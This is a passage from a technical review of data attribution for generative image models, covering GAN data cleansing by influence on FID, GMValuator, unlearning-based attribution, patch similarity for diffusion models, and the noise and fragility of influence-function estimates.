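Removing training images at random and fully retraining the GAN lowered FID by 0.20 at 30% removal and by 0.34 at 50%, even though random removal should not improve a GAN. Terashita and colleagues suspect that the removal acts like a change in the learning rate because it shrinks the gradient. Their retraining doesn't reweight the remaining images, so a 30% cut reduces the total weight of the real images in the discriminator's objective to 0.7 of its former value, while the weight of the generated images stays the same. This changes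 the balance between real and generated images as well as the size of the steps. If the generator matched the data perfectly, the best discriminator would output $0.7/1.7=0.41$ instead of 0.5.

Every other selection method benefits from the same side effect. ITD was significantly better than random selection in a t-test, but the margin depends on the number of images removed. At 10% removal, ITD lowered FID by 0.32 and random removal lowered it by 0.06. At 50%, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34, so removing a random half of the dataset worked almost as well. Dividing by the number of images that remain would have given a cleaner test.

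On the simplest task, outlier detection did about as well as ITD when 10% of the training points were removed, but worse when 5% were. In 2025, Terashita and colleagues trained the four-parameter GAN on 1,000 numbers, about 95% of them from a Gaussian centred on 1 and the rest, as contamination, from one centred on $-2$. The test data came only from the first Gaussian. Removing the 10% of points with the most harmful estimated influence raised the average log-likelihood of the test data by 11.39 with ITD and 10.48 with AID, apparently in hundredths, the unit used in the 2021 paper. Isolation Forest raised it by 11.48, and random removal lowered it by 1.07. At 5% removal, the gain was 10.98 with ITD and 8.72 with Isolation Forest. The harmful points were outliers by design, so a detector that ignores the GAN could find them.

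Terashita and colleagues found in 2021 that removing images chosen by their influence on the discriminator's loss improved all three metrics, which is surprising if that loss is a poor guide to quality. They retrained only the last epoch and used 15 seeds. The best FID change on MNIST was $-0.20$ with influence on the discriminator's loss and $-0.38$ with influence on FID. They concluded that the discriminator's loss weakly measures the generator's performance.

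The 2025 paper concludes that the baseline failed apart from small improvements in one setting. Its last-epoch retraining results support this, since FID rose slightly, but its other results do not. With full retraining and ITD, the baseline's FID change of $-0.33$ was close to the best result. In the one-dimensional task, the baseline raised the log-likelihood by 7.45 with ITD and 9.30 with AID. The last-epoch experiments of 2021 and 2025 used nearly the same GAN and data, but their results had opposite signs, so the baseline seems more fragile than useless.

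### StyleGAN and cat photographs

The only test on a large GAN used a StyleGAN that Terashita and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,336 cat photographs. They scored the photographs by influence on FID, removed between 0.1% and 90% of them, and retrained. Removing the photographs ITD selected improved FID the most, both with full retraining and with retraining of only the last epoch. The last-epoch gain was small, probably because the final images come from a running average of the generator's weights, which one epoch only partly changes.

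They also measured density and coverage. Density is high when generated images fall in regions where real images are close together, and it mainly reflects quality. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, so it reflects diversity. For each method, the table shows results at the removal rate with the best FID on the held-out photographs.

| How they chose the images | Coverage | Change in coverage | Density | Change in density |
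|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.696 | | 0.738 | |
| Random | 0.691 | −0.005 | 0.772 | +0.034 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.693 | −0.003 | 0.790 | +0.052 |
| Influence on FID, AID | 0.702 | +0.006 | 0.822 | +0.084 |
| Influence on FID, ITD | 0.717 | +0.021 | 0.778 | +0.040 |

Density rose whichever images were removed, and ITD's gain was barely larger than that of random removal. A generator with fewer kinds of cat to learn can generate each kind better. The coverage result is more interesting because removing data would normally reduce diversity, yet ITD increased coverage by 2.1 percentage points.

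Terashita and colleagues call this increase significant, but they ran the StyleGAN experiment only once because of the computation it takes, so their result doesn't show how much coverage would vary with another seed. The FID values are also uncertain because the test set has only 1,111 photographs, or 2,222 with mirror images, which is just enough to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, say that a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 samples. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) warns that the effect of sample size can change comparisons between models even at practical scales.

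### What the harmful images have in common

Most of the harmful images that ITD found were ordinary, rather than blurred, mislabelled or badly cropped. On MNIST, they were largely 1s and 7s, the digits that the original generator produced too often. Many of the harmful cat photographs showed yellow cats with stripes, a common pattern in the dataset. The most helpful photographs included cats without stripes and seal point cats, which are rarer and have pale bodies and dark faces.

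After cleansing, the output for some latent codes changed from a 1 or a 7 to another digit, and for others from a striped yellow cat to one without stripes. The cats that AID and Isolation Forest selected showed no such clear pattern.

The discriminator explains why deleting good pictures of a digit can help. The best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)},$$

where $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated images. About 11% of MNIST digits are 1s. If the generator makes 20% of its images 1s, this discriminator gives a typical 1 a score of $0.11/0.31=0.35$. Removing half of the real 1s, without reweighting the rest, lowers the score to $0.055/0.255=0.22$. The generator then has a stronger reason to turn some of its 1s into something else. Cleansing makes the training set less faithful to the true distribution in order to counteract a fault in the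 generator.

The same explanation applies to the contaminated one-dimensional data. Compared with clean held-out data, a generator that puts any probability near $-2$ produces too many samples there, so training points near $-2$ are harmful. The method can therefore find bad data if the held-out set is free of it. This explanation also shows why outlier removal did so badly on MNIST. Isolation Forest flagged digits that were hard to classify, and removing unusual images reduces variety, which worsens both metrics.

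Whether a training image is harmful depends on the particular trained generator. In 2021, Terashita and colleagues compared training runs with five random seeds. For the two-dimensional Gaussian, the harmful points lay wherever that run's generator had put too much density, and this region differed between runs. With one seed on MNIST, the generator produced hardly any 6s, and many of the most helpful images were 6s. With another seed, 7s were often harmful and 4s never were.

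They describe the consistency on MNIST as only moderate. The pattern was clear for the two seeds whose FID improved most, by 0.85 and 0.71. For the other three, FID changed by $-0.45$, $-0.12$ and $+0.09$. Permanently deleting such images from a dataset would be unwise, because the next training run may overproduce something else. The cleansing experiments don't test for this, since full retraining repeats the original run from the same starting parameters. Giving more weight to underproduced images might achieve the same correction without removing any, though neither paper tries it.

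### Whether cleansing only improves the metric

Removing training images chosen for their effect on one metric can also improve other metrics. This is Terashita and colleagues' main response to the objection that the method improves only the metric used to choose the images. On MNIST, removing images by their influence on the inception score also lowered FID, and removing them by their influence on FID raised the inception score. On the cat images, selection by FID improved density and coverage.

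These checks are not fully independent, because both MNIST metrics use the same digit classifier, and FID, density and coverage all use the same Inception features of the cats. If the shared features don't capture a defect, no metric in that comparison can detect it. Evaluating on separate test images guards against overfitting to the held-out sample but doesn't solve this problem. The 2021 paper reports that cleansing made the digits more diverse but did not seem to make them sharper or more realistic.

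FID can miss severe defects in images. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes an experiment that adjusts 512 noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features match those of real photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, which is better than the 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set. Sources disagree about what FID overlooks in less extreme cases. Terashita and colleagues cite evidence that it is more sensitive to texture than to shape, while *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that recognition features are built to ignore texture, sharpness and local coherence.

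Data cleansing can exploit these weaknesses much less than direct changes to pixels can, because it can only keep or drop real images, and the GAN still has to fool a discriminator that uses no Inception features. Reducing overproduction is also a believable improvement in its own right, because a generator that draws too many 1s is worse than one that draws the right number. The gains in diversity therefore still hold, but the experiments provide little evidence about quality in any other sense.

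A stronger test would use features from several unrelated networks. Yang and colleagues propose such a measure, which divides a generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation images in each of six feature spaces and averages the ratios. Real validation images have an ordinary FID of 1.68 on the ImageNet dataset. Recent generators score better than that, yet people can still tell generated images from real ones. Under the six-space measure, real images score 1 and Yang and colleagues' best model scores 1.89. Harm scores could also use this measure, since the gradient of an average of metrics is the average of their gradients.

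In the same work, Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on FID and reached an FID of 0.72. They used statistics from tens of thousands of recent images but computed gradients through only about a thousand at a time. This training follows the gradient of FID with respect to the generator's parameters, which is also the first step in computing a harm score. A developer who only wants a lower FID can now train for it directly, without deleting any data. Harm scores are more useful for showing which parts of a training set a generator has learned to overproduce.

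## Tracing a single generated image to training images

The image a generator produces from a particular latent code can change even if its overall distribution of images does not. For example, suppose one generator maps a zero-mean Gaussian number $z$ to $m + sz$ and another maps it to $m - sz$. Both produce the same distribution because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, but with $m = 0$, $s = 1$ and $z = 2$, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs $-2$.

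The generators $m + sz$ and $m - sz$ fit the training data equally well. If training on the full dataset happens to produce the first and retraining without one image produces the second, the output for $z = 2$ changes by $4s$, but not because the image was removed. The problem is worse with two or more latent dimensions, because every rotation of a Gaussian latent space gives another equivalent generator. "The same generated image after retraining" therefore has no definite meaning unless we specify the question further.

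One option is to pair the two runs, giving them the same starting parameters and random draws, and compare their outputs for the same code. The other is to ignore the code and compare how likely each model is to produce the image. These options give different answers for the five training points used earlier, $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$. Fitting $m + sz$ to them gives $m = 0$ and $s = 1.41$, so the code $z = 2$ produces 2.83. Without the point 2, the fit gives $m = -0.5$ and $s = 1.12$, and the same code produces 1.74, or $-2.74$ if the sign of $s$ flips during retraining. The log-density at 2.83 falls by 2.20 whether or not the sign flips.

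Terashita and colleagues pair the runs for GANs and compute their evaluation metrics on the same latent codes before and after removal. Pairing is essential for tracing a single image, because two generators with mirrored latent spaces produce different images from the same code. It matters less for a metric, since two such generators get nearly the same score on a large set of images. Kong and Chaudhuri's VAE-TracIn takes the likelihood approach, using the ELBO, and works on generated images as well as real ones.

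### Why the likelihood approach is hard for a GAN

A GAN gives no way to compute an image's likelihood, and the likelihood would not help with attribution even if we could compute it. A generator with a 100-dimensional code and 784 output pixels can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in pixel space. Retraining without one training image moves the surface slightly, so the original generated image almost certainly no longer lies exactly on it. Its log-likelihood then drops to minus infinity, whichever training image we left out.

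Adding Gaussian noise to the generated images makes the density finite, but the answer then depends on how much noise we add. We can also search for the code whose output is closest to the image, and check whether the remaining distance grows after retraining. This tests whether the generator can still make the image, but doesn't measure how often it does. In the one-dimensional example, any generator with a nonzero $s$ can output any number, so the distance would always be zero.

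Diffusion models largely avoid this difficulty. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave different diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 the same starting noise and found that they produced nearly identical images. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the image pairs passed a strict copy-detection threshold. Two kinds of GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and two kinds of VAE trained on MNIST lacked this consistency. Models can lack it and still capture the underlying distribution, although Zhang and colleagues infer that GANs and VAEs fail to do so. For example, the generators $m + sz$ and $m - sz$ can both capture the distribution perfectly and still give different outputs for every code except zero.

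We might instead be able to match the codes after retraining. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) reports that separately trained copies of one image autoencoder can be aligned with a map fitted to 1,000 anchor images, with little visible difference in the results. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024) cites earlier work that linked a VAE's latent space to a GAN's with a linear map and lost little image quality. But the map could absorb the effect we want to measure. In the five-point example, the retrained generator still outputs 2.83, but at $z = 2.98$. A map that can shift and stretch codes would send 2 to 2.98, and we would measure no influence. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections would keep the change visible, but the autoencoders in the alignment study were related by a wider class of transformations.

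### Resemblance and influence

Searching for the training images that most resemble the generated one avoids these difficulties because it requires no retraining, but it doesn't measure how much each image influenced the output. The search ranks every near-duplicate of the generated image at the top, although removing any one of them from the training set would change almost nothing.

Training images that don't resemble a generated image can also influence it. In the five-point example, the training points with the largest effect on the density at 0 were $-2$ and $2$, the two farthest from 0. In the GAN cleansing experiments, removing 1s and 7s made some latent codes produce other digits.

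A training image can resemble a generated image and still have a negative influence on it. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, attribute each denoising step of a diffusion model separately. Their target is the distribution of final images that could still follow from a partly denoised one, so their approach belongs with those that target likelihood. As denoising proceeds, the training images that push the process away from the final image increasingly resemble it. Once denoising had determined that one generated image would show a horse, the strongest negative influences began to include training images of horses, which a similarity search would have credited with helping to produce it.

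### GMValuator

The main similarity method tested on both GANs and VAEs comes from Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *GMValuator*. It needs the training images and a set of generated images, but not the model's parameters, and works as follows:

1. Turn each image into a short vector with a pretrained network such as the image-text model CLIP.
2. Compress the vectors by cutting each into pieces and replacing every piece with the nearest of a few typical ones. Comparing compressed vectors is fast, and this step picks out the training images most similar to each generated image $j$.
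3. Compute a more careful distance $d_{ij}$ between each selected training image $i$ and the generated image. The choices include pixel distance and DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgements of similarity. Keep the $k$ closest images.
4. Rate the generated image's quality with another network, which gives a score $q_j$ between 0 and 1.
5. Divide that quality score among the $k$ images, and give every other training image zero:

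$$V_{ij} = q_j\,\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{-d_{lj}}}.$$

The scores $V_{ij}$ answer the question about one generated image. Adding them up over all the generated images gives the training image's total value.

Suppose a generated image has quality 0.5 and its three closest training images are at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Their shares are 43%, 35% and 21%, and multiplying each share by the quality gives scores of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.11. If the closest training image also scores 0.32 for another generated image, its total value is 0.54.

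These shares depend on the units of distance. If all the distances lie between 0 and 1, even an exact copy gets at most 2.7 times the score of any other contributor. Multiplying the three distances in the example by ten would raise the closest image's share from 43% to 88%. The scores are never negative, so the method cannot identify opponents. Yang, Deng and colleagues assume a training set without duplicates, which avoids the most obvious conflict between the scores and influence, but near-duplicates would still share the credit.

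Their theoretical argument defines the true contributors as the $K$ training images that would let an ideal generator, trained only on them, best reproduce the attributes of the generated images. This definition does not involve removal either, so an image can be a true contributor even if other images in the full dataset could easily replace it.

### What the GMValuator tests measured

Yang, Deng and colleagues first checked how many of the top-ranked training images belonged to the same class as the generated image, averaging over 100 generated images. The table gives results for the DreamSim version.

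| Model and dataset | Method | Same class, top 30 | Same class, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, MNIST | VAE-TracIn | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| VAE, MNIST | GMValuator | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | VAE-TracIn | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | GMValuator | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| GAN, MNIST | GMValuator | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | GMValuator | 70.3% | 65.2% |

VAE-TracIn's CIFAR-10 result is below the 10% expected by chance. An error in the ranking or the counting seems more likely than underfitting by the VAE, the explanation Yang, Deng and colleagues suggest. The percentages for the top 30, 50 and 100 images all correspond to an average of about 1.9 images of the right class. Extending the list from 30 to 100 images thus added essentially none, although 70 images picked at random would include about seven.

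The MNIST comparison is more believable, but a network built to recognize what people see as similar has an obvious advantage when the test is whether images share a class. A correct influence method could also do worse on this test, because a training image from another class can influence the generated image.

A test on celebrity faces generated by a version of StyleGAN compared attributes instead of classes. Among the top five training images, 99.2% matched the generated face in gender, 97.8% in whether it wore a hat and 96.8% in whether it wore glasses. The gender result is impressive, but the hat and glasses results are less so if two faces without the item count as a match. Only about 5% of the faces in CelebA wear hats, so two random faces would agree on hats about 91% of the time.

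For the GAN comparison, Yang, Deng and colleagues added 100 noisy images to MNIST, trained a DCGAN and ranked the training images by value. GMValuator ranked the noisy images lower than the influence method of Terashita and colleagues did. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a noisy image resembles few generated digits and so is rarely in the top $k$ for any of them. The influence method is less likely to rank the noisy images low, because 100 images among tens of thousands may hardly change a metric.

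None of these tests involved removing an image and retraining the model. In the closest experiment, the researchers split CIFAR-10's aeroplanes into two groups and trained a BigGAN on one of them. The aeroplanes used in training had an average value of 1.63, compared with 0.32 for the others, and a diffusion model gave a similar contrast. But the researchers made the split using a map of the images' features, so that the two groups did not overlap. Any generator that imitates its training set would produce images closer to the group it was trained on. The result shows that the values can separate training data from visibly different unused data, but it does not show which of the training images mattered.

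Yang, Deng and colleagues criticize the earlier GAN method for giving different answers for different metrics. It does, although selecting images by one metric did improve others in the cleansing experiments. They also object, fairly, that influence methods suit non-convex losses poorly and that each of the two earlier methods works for only one kind of model. They attribute VAE-TracIn's slowness to estimating the Hessian, but the method never estimates it.

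GMValuator is faster than VAE-TracIn for VAEs. Attributing one generated MNIST image took 48 seconds with VAE-TracIn and 1.7 seconds with the DreamSim version of GMValuator, or 0.25 seconds without the careful distances of step 3. For the GAN, the DreamSim version, which is the most accurate, was slower than the influence method, taking about 17,100 seconds to value the whole training set compared with about 14,500.

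### Attribution by unlearning

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) make the model forget the generated image $x'$ and credit the training images whose loss rises most. This takes one round of unlearning per generated image. The alternative, making the model forget each training image in turn and checking how badly it then fits $x'$, would take one round per training image.

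Simply maximizing the loss on $x'$ would wreck the model's knowledge of everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving parameters that matter to the training set, measured by the Fisher information $F$, which approximates how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. They keep only its diagonal, so each parameter gets its own penalty. One update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(x';\theta),$$

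where $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the score of training image $x_i$ is $\ell(x_i;\theta') - \ell(x_i;\theta)$. For a small step, this is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x';\theta),$$

which is Koh and Liang's influence formula with $F$ in place of the Hessian, up to the constant $\alpha$. Since $F$ is symmetric, forgetting $x'$ and looking at $x_i$ gives the same product as forgetting $x_i$ and looking at $x'$. That is why the reversal works.

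For example, let $F$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let the generated image's gradient be $(2, 1)$. Multiplying this gradient by $F^{-1}$ gives $(0.5, 1)$. Leaving out the constant, a training image with gradient $(1, 3)$ then scores 3.5 and one with gradient $(3, 0)$ scores 1.5. Plain dot products would give 5 and 6, ranking the second image higher.

Unlike GMValuator, this method was tested by removing training images. Wang and colleagues took a diffusion model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs and generated 110 images. For each image and each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked photographs and retrained the model from scratch. The table shows how much the loss on the generated image rose, in thousandths. DINO is an image network trained without labels. TRAK and D-TRAK compare gradients, and D-TRAK is adapted to diffusion models.

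| How they chose the photographs | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pixel similarity | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Removing random photographs raised the loss by 3.5 regardless of how many were removed. That much probably comes from retraining itself, because a model fits its own output better than a newly trained model does. Beyond this baseline, removing 4,000 photographs raised the loss by 6.3 when they were selected by unlearning and by 4.6, about three-quarters as much, when they were selected by DINO similarity. The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal, since selecting by pixel similarity had almost no effect beyond the baseline. The results for unlearning and D-TRAK are too close to distinguish, given standard errors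 of about 0.3 at 4,000 photographs.

Without the penalty, unlearning did no better than random. Wang and colleagues got better results by changing only the parameters through which the caption affects the image. As a second check, they regenerated each image from the same noise and caption, and D-TRAK changed the pixels more than unlearning did. That check relies on diffusion models giving consistent images for the same noise, so it would mean little for independently trained GANs or VAEs.

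*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies unlearning to whole groups of training images, such as a class or an artistic style. It makes the model forget one group at a time and measures how far the ELBO of the generated image falls. Ten groups require only ten rounds of unlearning, and the resulting models can be reused for every generated image.

The results were compared with diffusion models retrained without each CIFAR-10 class. For 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, unlearning correctly identified the class whose removal lowered the ELBO most, compared with 71.6% for DAS, a gradient method, and 66.2% for CLIP similarity. Even with classes as distinct as aeroplanes and frogs, the class that looked most similar was often not the one that mattered most, though some of the mismatch may be noise in the retrained models. The main advantage of unlearning was speed, as it took about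 2 hours, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

On 16 artistic styles, group unlearning reached 45.6% and CLIP similarity reached 33.8%. Wang and colleagues' method, which scores single images, reached 4.7%, slightly below chance.

### Unlearning in a VAE or a GAN

Murata and colleagues mention attribution by unlearning for text-to-image and text-to-music models, but not for GANs or VAEs. There seems to be no published version for either.

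A VAE meets the main requirement, a loss for every image. One could raise the negative ELBO of a generated image under a Fisher penalty, then compare each training image's loss before and after the update, using the same random codes both times so that sampling noise mostly cancels. However, the encoder alone can raise the loss by mapping the generated image to the wrong codes, while the decoder continues to produce it. Updating only the decoder would prevent this. A second difficulty is that a VAE usually reconstructs its own output almost perfectly, so the decoder gradient is mostly noise. VAE-TracIn has the same weakness with generated images, which may partly explain why it matched fewer digits in the GMValuator test than Kong and Chaudhuri found for real test images.

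For a GAN, the reversal of roles breaks down. The matrix that connects the generator to the training images is the joint Jacobian $J$, which is not symmetric. In the two-parameter GAN used earlier,

$$J^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The effect of a training image on the generator depends on the upper right entry of $J^{-1}$, which is $1$. If we ignored the generated value and looked at the training image, we would use the lower left entry, $-1$, and every score would have the wrong sign. Using the transpose of $J^{-1}$ fixes this, but it gives the existing AID estimator of Terashita and colleagues.

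Making the GAN forget a group of training images and then checking how the generated image changes looks more promising. Methods for making a GAN forget training data already exist, such as the one in *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (2023), although they are meant for deletion. Unlearning starts from the original generator, so latent codes should keep roughly their old meanings. One could then compare the images that the original and modified generators make from the same code, without computing a likelihood. The comparison would depend on how well the unlearning worked. Checking the unlearning against retraining would bring back the problem that the same code can mean different things in separately trained generators, unless the runs were paired.

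### Similarity between patches

A similarity measure can predict the effect of removing training images fairly well if it reflects how a particular kind of model generalizes. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ideal denoiser for a finite training set, which averages the training images, giving less weight to those farther from the noisy image. This denoiser could only reproduce its training set. A related theory of convolutional diffusion models applies the same averaging to small patches, which lets a model combine pieces of different images.

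One method, which does not use the trained model, adds noise to the generated image and compares each of its patches with every patch in the training set. A training patch's weight depends on the squared distance between the two patches, divided by twice the variance of the noise. For each patch of the generated image, the method sums each training image's 100 largest weights. It then adds these sums over all patch positions and averages the totals over five noise levels to score the training image. The calculation also includes comparisons at half resolution.

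Zhao and colleagues trained diffusion models on 64 random halves of each dataset. They predicted each model's loss on a generated image by adding up the scores of the training images in its half, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 11.1% for D-TRAK, 7.4% for patch similarity, 1.7% for CLIP similarity and 1.0% for TracIn. In a separate test on faces, they removed the 1,000 top-ranked images, retrained the model and generated a picture from the same noise. The picture changed slightly more when the removed images were ranked by patch similarity (median pixel distance 14.4) than by D-TRAK (13.2).

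These correlations are low for every method, but patches did several times better than whole-image resemblance, which was a poor guide. The result does not apply directly to GANs or VAEs, because the weights come from the mathematics of denoising and Zhao and colleagues tuned the patch sizes against retrained diffusion models. A method that does not use the model also gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. Two GANs that overproduce different digits would get identical attributions for the same image, even though Terashita and colleagues found that the harmful training images differed between runs.

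## What counts as an image's true influence, and how noisy it is

To judge whether an influence estimate is accurate, we need a true value to compare it with. Papers on GANs and VAEs use three different true values, and an estimate can match one but not the others. We write $f(\mathcal{D},\omega)$ for the quantity of interest after training on dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where $\omega$ is everything random in a training run, such as the starting parameters, batch order and latent codes. We write $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ for the dataset without image $x_i$.

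### One run, many runs or a few steps

Terashita and colleagues repeat a GAN's training run without the image and keep the randomness $\omega$ fixed, so the true influence is $f(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\omega) - f(\mathcal{D},\omega)$. This is the right comparison for finding out how one existing model would have turned out without the image.

The **effect of retraining without an image, averaged over many runs**, is in its simplest form $\mathbb{E}_\omega f(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\omega) - \mathbb{E}_\omega f(\mathcal{D},\omega)$. The K-fold memorization score is a version that also averages over data splits. An average suits questions about a training procedure, such as whether a hospital should include a patient's scan in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

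Kong and Chaudhuri check VAE-TracIn against **the change in loss between consecutive checkpoints**, $\ell(x';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(x';\theta_t)$. They saved 1,000 checkpoints during the first 1,000 steps, so each comparison covers about one step. They don't leave any image out of training. The comparison measures how the images in one batch changed the model at a single point in training.

A model with one parameter shows how far apart these values can be. Suppose it learns the mean of 100 numbers by taking them one at a time in random order and moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each. The mean is 1, and one of the numbers is 5. When the estimate is near 1, a step on the 5 raises it by about 0.4. Each later step shrinks the difference between the estimates from runs with and without the 5 by 10%.

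| What we measure | How much the 5 raises the final estimate |
|---|---|
| Change during the step itself | 0.4 |
| Same run without the 5, if the 5 came last | 0.4 |
| Same run without the 5, if 30 steps followed | 0.017 |
| Average over all orders | 0.04 |

All of these values are correct. The average also equals the drop in the mean when the 5 is removed from the dataset. If the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, the order would matter less and the single-run values would be closer to the average.

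In a GAN, lowering the learning rate may not reduce the noise enough, because different seeds can lead to different faults. Suppose that removing one training image of a 7 improves a metric by 0.3 in a run that produces too many 7s and worsens it by 0.3 in a run that produces too few. The image's average influence over the two runs is zero, although it has a large effect in both.

### How many retrainings it takes

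The average over runs is the hardest value to measure. Suppose that removing an image shifts a quantity by $d = 0.01$, and that the quantity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. If we train $n$ models with the image and $n$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to equal two standard errors, we need

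$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2} = 800,$$

which means 800 retrainings with the image and 800 without. Even then, we would detect the shift only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, we would need about 1,600 on each side.

The models trained with the image can be reused for every image in the dataset, but the 800 trained without it can be used only for that image, so 50,000 images would require 40 million runs. Training each model on a random half of the data requires far fewer runs, since 1,600 models would give every image about 800 models trained with it and 800 without it. However, the result then applies to models trained on half as much data, and the changing mix of other images adds noise.

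For each image, Van den Burg and Williams have 90 models trained with it and 10 trained without it. A plain difference of averages would have a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{1/90+1/10} = \sigma/3$, where $\sigma$ is the seed-to-seed standard deviation, so an effect has to be two-thirds of $\sigma$ to reach two standard errors. This is precise enough to find the most memorized images but not to measure a typical image's influence.

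Using the same randomness in both runs of a pair reduces the noise. If their results have correlation $\rho$, the number of pairs needed falls to $8\sigma^2(1-\rho)/d^2$, which is 80 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 8 for $\rho = 0.99$. The benefit disappears if a small change early in training makes the two runs diverge, because $\rho$ then drops towards zero.

Terashita and colleagues pair their runs and, for each seed, compare the estimated ranking of images with the true ranking in that run. They then average the agreement over seeds, rather than the influence itself. A method could therefore score perfectly in their test even if the true ranking changed completely from one seed to the next.

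### Removing groups of images

A group's influence is easier to measure than a single image's because the effect grows with the group's size while the seed noise stays about the same. If ten images each shift a quantity by 0.01 in the same direction and the effects add up, the total shift is 0.1, and 8 retrainings on each side are enough instead of 800. If the effects have random signs, the total grows only with the square root of the group's size, and about 80 are needed on each side.

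Deng and colleagues note that work on groups of images often assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its images' individual effects. This assumption can fail even in a simple model. The table shows how removing two points at once changes the loss at 0 for the earlier Gaussian, fitted to $-2, -1, 0, 1, 2$.

| Points removed | Sum of the two single influences | Actual influence of the pair |
|---|---|---|
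| −2 and 2 | −0.270 | −0.549 |
| −1 and 1 | +0.118 | +0.144 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.076 | +0.201 |

For the pair 1 and 2, the sum has the wrong sign. Removing 2 alone lowers the loss at 0, as before. Removing 1 as well moves the centre to $-1$, and the narrower curve has little density as far away as 0.

Such effects are also hard to separate from noise. When Kong and Chaudhuri removed images with high self-influence from a VAE's training set, removing the first 4 lowered the test loss by $0.03 \times 10^{-3}$. Removing 1,024 lowered it by only $0.06 \times 10^{-3}$. At the rate of the first 4, the drop would have been $7.7 \times 10^{-3}$, more than the whole test loss. Without error bars, we can't tell whether the later images mattered far less or the first drop was mostly seed noise.

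### Are influence functions fragile?

Koh and Liang found their close match between estimates and retraining with logistic regression, which has a convex loss. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the same estimator on neural networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, because the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared estimated and actual influence over the top sixth of the training flowers.

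The rank correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and gives the loss more curvature. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51, the Hessian had no inverse until Basu and colleagues added a damping term, and the estimated parameter changes were much further from the real ones. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. These correlations cover at most 25 flowers, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

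Approximating the inverse Hessian instead of computing it made little difference on Iris. On the much larger ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results. Part of the disagreement in large networks may therefore come from the retraining results, which are treated as the true values. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the method.

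*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* replies that the estimates are accurate, but for a local question. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^*$, it asks which nearby parameters would fit $x_i$ less well while leaving the network's outputs on the training set almost unchanged. For a squared-error loss, where $y_j(\theta)$ is the output for training image $j$, the answer is the $\theta$ that minimizes

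$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \tfrac12\|y_j(\theta)-y_j(\theta^*)\|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(x_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping. The paper calls this solution the proximal Bregman response function.

The one-parameter model shows the difference from retraining. Suppose training on the 100 numbers stopped early, with the estimate at 0.8 instead of 1. Without damping, removing the 5 moves the local solution by $-0.042$, and the influence function gives the same value. Continuing to train on the other 99 numbers until convergence takes the estimate to 0.96, a change of $+0.16$. That change comes mostly from finishing the training. A fairer comparison would train just as long with the 5 included, which gives 1, so removing the 5 changes the estimate by $-0.04$. Terashita and colleagues avoid the problem because both of their runs are the same length.

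Across tasks that included image reconstruction, influence functions matched the local solution closely and often matched retraining poorly.

This reply does not fully explain the Iris results. Basu and colleagues trained those networks to convergence over 60,000 steps and started retraining from the resulting parameters, so neither a new random start nor unfinished training can account for much of the mismatch. Damping and the linear approximation are more likely causes.

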